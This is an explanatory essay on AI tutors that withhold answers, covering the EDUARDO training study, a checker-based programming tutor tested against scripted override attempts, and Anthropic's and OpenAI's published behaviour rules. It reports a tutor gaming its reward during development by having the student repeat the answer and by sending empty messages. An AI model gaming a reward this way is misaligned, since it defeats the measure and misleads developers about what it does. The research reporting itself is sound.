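Macina, Kapur and Sachan designed EDUARDO's training to be closer to a real test. The simulated student first tries a new version of the problem 16 times, then discusses the original problem with the tutor. Afterwards, software replaces all the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", and the student tries the new version another 16 times, seeing only its own messages.

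If the share of correct attempts rises from p to q, the gain is (q − p)/(1 − p), the fraction of the possible improvement that the student achieved. One problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its new version uses 34,034. The student solved the new version about 19% of the time before tutoring. If it reached 50% afterwards, the gain would be 0.31 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.38. A tutor that says something false or hands over the solution gets a reward of −0.2, whatever the student's gain. Very long replies also reduce the reward.

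As the researchers expected, hiding the tutor's messages removed the benefit of giving away answers, but the tutor still gave them away. A small version of EDUARDO handed over the solution in 61% of conversations without the −0.2 penalty and 31% with it. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25 respectively. Without the penalty, giving away answers neither raised nor lowered the tutor's reward, so training didn't discourage it.

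This comparison used one training run for each version, so the exact figures are uncertain. But it shows a serious weakness of the simulated student, which gained about as much from a tutor that gave away the solution as from one that mostly didn't. Models that gave it away in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14. A developer who chose between tutors by the student's gain alone would hardly notice which ones gave away solutions.

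The tutor also found ways to cheat during development. In one, it told the student the answer and asked them to repeat it, so that it appeared in the student's messages, which stayed visible. In another, it sent messages with no content and got credit for what the student worked out alone.

Some of the changes in the finished 27B model look like better teaching. The share of the tutor's moves that asked for a justification rose from 9% to 22%, while the share that supplied answers fell from 16% to 2%. But the tutor stopped asking students to work independently. Each training conversation covers one problem, so training never rewards the tutor for letting the student do the next one alone. The objective is still short-sighted, but it now covers a whole problem instead of a single reply.

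EDUARDO's reward is the closest of these to a measure of learning, because the new problem tests near transfer. But the simulated student's parameters never change, so everything it "learns" is in the messages in its context and is gone when the next conversation starts. The test is like an open-notes exam taken right after the lesson, and it can't measure retention.

Researchers can include real students, but this is much slower. In the Taipei trial, pupils practised on problems chosen by reinforcement learning and then sat an exam on paper. By contrast, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested their tutors only with simulated students and benchmarks, as did the EDUARDO team.

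### Checking each reply before the student sees it

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and control it with other software. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a tutor for two university programming courses. It ranks help on eight levels, from encouragement to the full solution. The levels in between include a leading question and a worked example of a different problem.

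For each message from a student, ordinary code sets the highest level of help allowed. It uses the tutor's record of what the student has mastered, and students who know less can get more help. The code doesn't use the message itself, so nothing the student writes in it can raise the limit. A language model then drafts a reply within the limit, and a second program removes any solution code it recognises. In risky situations, such as when the student demands the answer, another language model checks the draft. This model isn't shown the student's message either, so the student can't manipulate it directly. If it rejects the draft, the tutor rewrites the reply once. If the new draft still contains solution code, the student gets a standard pointer instead.

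Pisan tested the system with scripts of students who were honestly stuck, demanded answers, made up excuses or tried to override the tutor's instructions. The table shows how often the checker wanted to rewrite replies to honest students, which should be rare, and how often the tutor stayed within its limit:

| Run | Rewrites for honest students | Replies within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 54% |
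| Second | 43% | 96% |
| Third | 0% | 96% |
| Final | 0% | 100% |

A model judge can give misleading results. In the first run, about half of the violations it reported were false, because it hadn't received the course materials that the tutor was citing and so marked legitimate citations as unsupported. Excluding those errors, the tutor stayed within its limit about 77% of the time.

At first, Pisan's tutor gave away pieces of code. After Pisan blocked this, the tutor told students in words exactly which symbol was wrong, which gave away just as much of the answer. Pisan then had to tell the tutor to point to the right area and ask one question.

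Each run had only about two dozen messages, and a tutor that gets 24 out of 24 right could still have a true failure rate as high as about 12%. The final run also wasn't a fresh test, because Pisan had used the same scripts to find and fix the problems. Pisan makes no claim about learning. A planned trial would compare this tutor with no tutor and with a version that is allowed to explain solutions. Students would take a test without a tutor two weeks after finishing a unit.

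### Withholding the answer without teaching

A tutor that replied "What do you think?" to every message would get a perfect score for not leaking answers, but most students would learn nothing from it that they couldn't have learned alone.

Something close to this happened in the EDUARDO experiments. Before training, the small model often used up its text allowance on private reasoning, so 70% of its messages to the student were blank. It leaked in 17% of conversations, compared with 31% after training. Judged by leakage alone, the mostly silent tutor was better, but the simulated student gained 0.10 with it and 0.25 with the trained version.

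Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues produced another example by removing the student's success from the reward, leaving only the judges' approval. The tutor learned to satisfy the judges, leaking in just 3.4% of conversations, but it raised the student's solve rate by only 7.6 points, less than the untrained model did. LearnLM 2.0 leaked even less, in 0.9% of conversations, and raised the solve rate by 4.3 points. The researchers suggest that it may avoid leaks too strictly to help students who need more direct guidance.

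That may be unfair to LearnLM. In the British school trial, pupils helped by a version of LearnLM, with a human tutor checking its messages, did clearly better on the next topic than pupils who got written hints. They also did better than pupils with a human tutor alone, though chance could explain that difference. The human tutors may have made up for LearnLM's strictness, and the two studies may have used different versions. But its questions may also work better on a 14-year-old than on Llama-3.1-8B, in which case a developer who relied on the simulated student would have rejected a good tutor.

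## What developers tell their assistants to do for learners

Developers can use a prompt, training or a program that checks replies to make a model withhold answers. They also have to decide whether a general-purpose assistant should withhold the answer from a stranger who types in an equation. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. Both now warn against serving people's immediate wishes at the expense of their long-term interests, but they leave most decisions about help to the user or to whoever built the app.

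### Anthropic's rule on reliance

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave and which it also uses in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests "to their long-term detriment", and that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to do this. They ask Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

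Anthropic tells Claude that a person's reliance on it is acceptable if they "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it, unless the person has said they want to improve or Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in their interest.

It isn't always clear whether an algebra student who asks for the value of x needs the practice. If she mentions a test next week, Claude could reasonably infer that she does. If she types only the equation, Claude has little evidence either way. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, and Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat an unknown user as an adult unless there are signs otherwise. A single equation is inconclusive evidence of age, and they warn Claude against guessing from such evidence.

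Reflection may not help the learner much either. The Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base did worse on the exam than the control group but didn't think they had, so many of them might have endorsed their reliance on it. To realise they had done worse, they would have needed to compare their marks with the control group's. Askell and colleagues also want people to leave a conversation "feeling better off", but that feeling is a poor guide to learning for the same reason.

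In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that withholding help is never automatically the safe choice. They add that it usually has drawbacks, even when those drawbacks are worth accepting.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The first version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, already included a tutoring example in May 2024. In the example, which appears in *Introducing the Model Spec*, a developer tells the model to act as a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grade pupil and to give hints instead of the answer. If the pupil makes a conflicting request, the developer's instruction takes precedence.

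The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that the model can drop when the context suggests it should. OpenAI puts as many of its own instructions as it can in this last group, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

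OpenAI published a later version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. One of the new version's five core values is human agency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A tutor that teaches a student to solve the next equation alone would fit that description well.

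In the new version of its Model Spec, OpenAI also criticises something very close to a short-sighted objective. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need it, and that a model that privately decides what someone really wants risks paternalism. As a compromise, OpenAI lets the model point out overlooked consequences, including that a harder choice may serve the person better. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

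Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, compared the new version with an earlier one and thinks they are similar in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A request for a homework answer is difficult because the student's wish is clear and any harm falls on her.

Neither document reliably describes what students get. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The company made the same admission in 2025. Anthropic warns in the online preface to *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals. Someone would have to test the assistants on students' requests to find out how often they behave as the documents describe.

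### Whose instruction wins

Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 update left OpenAI's order of authority basically unchanged. Applied to the algebra student, the 2025 rules give these results:

| Where she is | What has happened so far | What she gets if she demands the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A school's tutoring app | The developer has told the model to give only hints | Another hint |
| An ordinary chat | Nothing | The answer |
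| An ordinary chat | She asked for hints only | The answer |

The last row follows from a rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person. This makes sense for most requests, since people change their minds, but it prevents a student from committing herself in advance. She can sincerely ask for hints at six o'clock and still cancel that request with one message at eleven. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, this kind of temptation leaves people worse off even when they resist it.

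Under the 2026 wording, the model could remind her that she had asked for hints, offer one more, and then give the answer if she still wanted it. This would make giving up slightly less automatic without overriding her. None of the trials described so far tested a reminder like this.

Anthropic's rules, written by Askell and colleagues, lead to the same result in the school's app. They let operators, the companies and individuals who build on Claude, prevent users from changing how it behaves. Operators don't have to give a reason if a legitimate one is plausible, and a tutoring company has an obvious reason to forbid full solutions.

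### Learning modes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added learning modes to their chatbots in 2025. Students could choose study mode from ChatGPT's tools menu. Anthropic first offered Claude's learning mode to universities, then let all users select it as a reply style. In Gemini, students could pick Guided Learning, which Google built with LearnLM. All three modes made the chatbot ask questions and work through a topic in stages instead of answering at once. At launch, students could easily leave these modes by switching back or starting a new chat.

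OpenAI built study mode by giving the ordinary model extra instructions. Macina, Kapur and Sachan's tests with a simulated student suggest that instructions can greatly reduce over-helping, but they don't show that real students learn more.

None of the trials described so far tested these modes as students find them in the apps. The British trial of LearnLM is related, but a human tutor checked every message. GPT Tutor may be a better guide to what such a mode can do, because it was also an ordinary model with a long prompt. Pupils who used it avoided the loss that others suffered with GPT Base, but did no better on the exam than pupils with textbooks. Newer models may do better, but a pupil at home can leave a learning mode more easily than the Turkish pupils could leave GPT Tutor.

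Hardman scores the study modes of general chatbots at about 3.5 out of 8, compared with 0.5 for ordinary chatbots. Tools earn points for features such as remembering the learner between sessions, reducing help over time, and judging success by delayed tests. The list is useful for identifying what the modes lack, but a tool could have all eight features and still teach badly.

Hardman's main complaint is that study modes keep asking questions regardless of what the student needs. Hardman prefers "study mates" that track a learner over time, and argues that the evidence shows they work better. One example is RiPPLE, a system from the University of Queensland in which students write practice questions, review each other's and get help from an AI companion. Hardman says RiPPLE has been proven with 80,000 students, but the number of users doesn't show how much they learned. The other main example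 is Khanmigo's move away from constant questioning, but the conversations that prompted it show that students were frustrated, not how much they learned from either version.

Companies can easily count users and ask them whether a mode helped, but both measures can look good even when learning doesn't last. Hardman mentions a 2026 study by Corbett and Tangen in which talking to an AI changed students' beliefs more than reading a textbook's correction did. That advantage had disappeared two months later, which a survey on the first day couldn't have shown.

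### Should an assistant withhold answers by default?

People disagree about what an assistant should do when nobody has chosen a mode. The arguments are stronger for some users than for others, so it helps to imagine three. The algebra student has ten equations due tomorrow. A programmer has an hour to repair his company's payment page. Another has set aside an evening to learn Trio, the library used in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, and has told the assistant so.

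One argument for withholding answers is that people often can't judge what helps them learn. The algebra student is likely to misjudge this, because ten correct answers look like success. The programmer with the deadline can easily tell whether customers can pay, which is what he cares about most, but he may misjudge whether the time he saves is worth the understanding he gives up. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study saved little or no time with AI on average, so some of them may have given up understanding for almost no gain. The trade would be better for the programmer if the assistant saved more time. The programmer learning Trio has judged her goal correctly, but when an error won't go away, she may convince herself that reading the full solution is the best way to learn.

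Another reason to withhold the answer is that any harm from giving it appears later. The algebra student won't find out until the test that she can't expand a bracket. The programmer with the deadline might also have trouble later, if the page breaks again and he doesn't understand his own repair. But his company is losing sales now, and he can ask for an explanation tomorrow. The programmer learning Trio is spending the evening on it entirely so that she can use it later, so she has the most to lose from an assistant that considers only its next reply.

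However, many adults want only the answer. That settles the case of the payment page, and it is why Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to teach everyone who asks for code. The algebra student may also want only the answer, but her teacher set the exercise so that she would do the work. Even the programmer learning Trio wants some plain answers. If she can't get the library to install, guiding questions would waste her time.

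### Not knowing who is asking

An assistant often can't tell whether an algebra question comes from a student or from her father checking her homework. OpenAI notes that a model running inside another company's software can't even know whether there is a separate user.

Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour giving the answer, since that can be a mistake too. Suppose a hint is worth b to someone who is practising and costs c to someone who only needs the answer. If the chance that the user is practising is p, a hint is the better reply when

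p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c/(b + c).

With invented values of b = 5 and c = 2, the assistant should start with a hint if the chance is above 29%. If the full answer is one click away, a hint barely inconveniences the father, so c might fall to 0.2. But if four in five students who are practising also click at once, b falls to 1, and the threshold becomes 17%. Making the answer easy to reach therefore makes a hint both less annoying and less useful. The best default depends on how many students would read the hint before clicking, which a company could measure.

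### Paternalism and the next tab

An assistant that refused to repair the payment page until the programmer had tried it himself would be plainly disrespectful. The same objection is weaker when a school does something similar to a 13-year-old, since schools exist partly to make children do useful things they wouldn't choose. But a teacher has authority over a pupil's work that a software company lacks. The company is carrying out the school's decision when the school asks for hints, but it is making that decision itself if it imposes them on everyone who seems young.

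The programmer learning Trio set the rule herself, so it isn't paternalistic for an assistant to follow it. If she asks for the code anyway, she may have changed her mind or just be tired, and the assistant can't tell which. Reminding her of the rule once and then doing as she asks seems a fair compromise, because she keeps the final say.

Students can also switch to another tool. The algebra student has good reason to, because her homework will look the same whichever chatbot she uses. If she leaves for one that gives full answers, the first company loses a user without helping her. The programmer with the deadline would leave too, and rightly so. The programmer learning Trio has little reason to leave, so she is the easiest of the three to help.

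In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI gives developers broad freedom because it assumes that those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". That is reasonable if users can judge what they are buying. But if students choose the tool that finishes their homework fastest, a developer whose restrictions help them learn will also be less competitive.

For a general assistant that knows nothing about the user, giving the answer and offering some practice seems the better default. Many of its users are adults with work to do, and those who don't want a hint can easily avoid it. In an app a school has chosen for teaching, the developer knows much more about who is asking and why, so it makes sense for the app to start by asking the student for an attempt and giving a hint. It should still show a worked example to a student who is still stuck after that.

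### Who should set the goal

Besides changing the default, developers and schools have several other options. They would affect the three users differently:

| Remedy | Student with homework | Programmer with a deadline | Programmer learning Trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the goal | Can say whatever gets the answer | Loses a few seconds | Gets hints |
| Let the teacher set the rule | Gets hints in the school's app only | No effect | No effect, unless she is on a course |
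| Offer a learning mode | Has to choose it herself | Can ignore it | Has a good reason to use it |
| Change assessment | Has a reason to understand the work | No effect | No effect |

Asking the user takes little effort, and it solves the problem of the father and daughter if both answer honestly. Asking every time would become tiresome, so the assistant might ask once and remember the answer. OpenAI's 2026 Spec has new guidance on using past conversations and memories. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should adjust to what it knows about someone without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. A note that the user is in ninth grade might justify starting with a hint, but not refusing an answer she has clearly asked for.

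The assistant should also tell her why it has started with a hint. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, argues that people need to understand how and why AI is treating them as it does, so that they can question it. A parent who gets vague replies because the assistant has assumed he is a child without telling him can't correct the mistake.

**Letting the teacher decide** gives the choice to someone who knows what the class is meant to practise. A teacher might allow full solutions for last year's material and only hints for this week's. The companies' rules already allow this, since a developer's instructions can outrank a pupil's. But teachers have to use the setting, and in the Maryland trial only two instructors had the tutoring mode switched on at the end of term, so nearly everyone else got the developer's default. A teacher's rule also applies only inside the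 app, so a student doing homework on her own laptop can get around it more easily than the Taipei pupils could.

**Offering the choice** respects everyone's wishes and helps people who already want to learn. Philip Oreopoulos, who helped run the Khanmigo trial, told Chalkbeat, an American education news site, that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but most students don't use it that way. In the same article, Sal Khan said Khan Academy's redesign was an attempt to make productive struggle "harder to sidestep".

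**Changing assessment** gives students a different incentive and leaves the chatbot as it is. In the Stanford course, students who had to solve a new version of a homework problem at a board did better in exams. A copied answer is less useful to a student preparing for that, whichever assistant she uses, so she may choose to ask for an explanation. Most schools wouldn't have enough staff for weekly tutorials in such small groups, though a short supervised quiz on the homework might have some of the same effect.

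A teacher could set the app to give hints and also hold a weekly quiz, so that pupils who got answers elsewhere would gain less from doing so.

### Are guided modes only a partial fix?

Liu and colleagues doubt that any change on the user's side can solve the problem. They expect Socratic AI, which teaches by asking questions, to help a little, but call such measures "band-aids" because people will still be tempted to hand over their work to AI. Their model of a good collaborator is a human mentor, who might help a student with one coding problem and then another, but would eventually notice that the student was only learning to rely on help, and would sit down to talk about it. They want developers to build assistants that develop people's long-term abilities in a similar way.

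Their experiments don't test this claim, because none of them included a guided chatbot. The results with GPT Tutor suggest that a guided chatbot can prevent real harm without retraining the model, at least when it has teachers' notes to work from and pupils use it in a supervised lesson.

The argument about temptation also applies to Liu and colleagues' remedy. If one company trained its assistant to support students' long-term skills, the assistant would give better help, but students who wanted answers could still get them from another company's assistant. The temptation would remain unless most companies changed together or schools made copying less worthwhile.

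But Liu and colleagues are right that a learning mode students must choose will probably miss many who need it. In Robinson and colleagues' trials, the children who used the reading tutor on their own were more likely to be good readers already. Liu and colleagues suspect that students with fewer academic resources are the most vulnerable to AI's effects. If keener or stronger students choose the learning mode and the rest copy answers, the mode could help those who use it and still widen the gap between the two groups.

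A general assistant could do part of what the mentor does without a separate mode. It could answer a student's first equation in full and, when she sent a fourth similar one, point out the pattern and suggest that she try the next line herself. By then it would have much better evidence that she was doing an exercise than from a single message. This would fit both companies' rules because the assistant could still give her the answer if she insisted. If she started a new chat for each equation, though, an assistant without memory would never notice the pattern.
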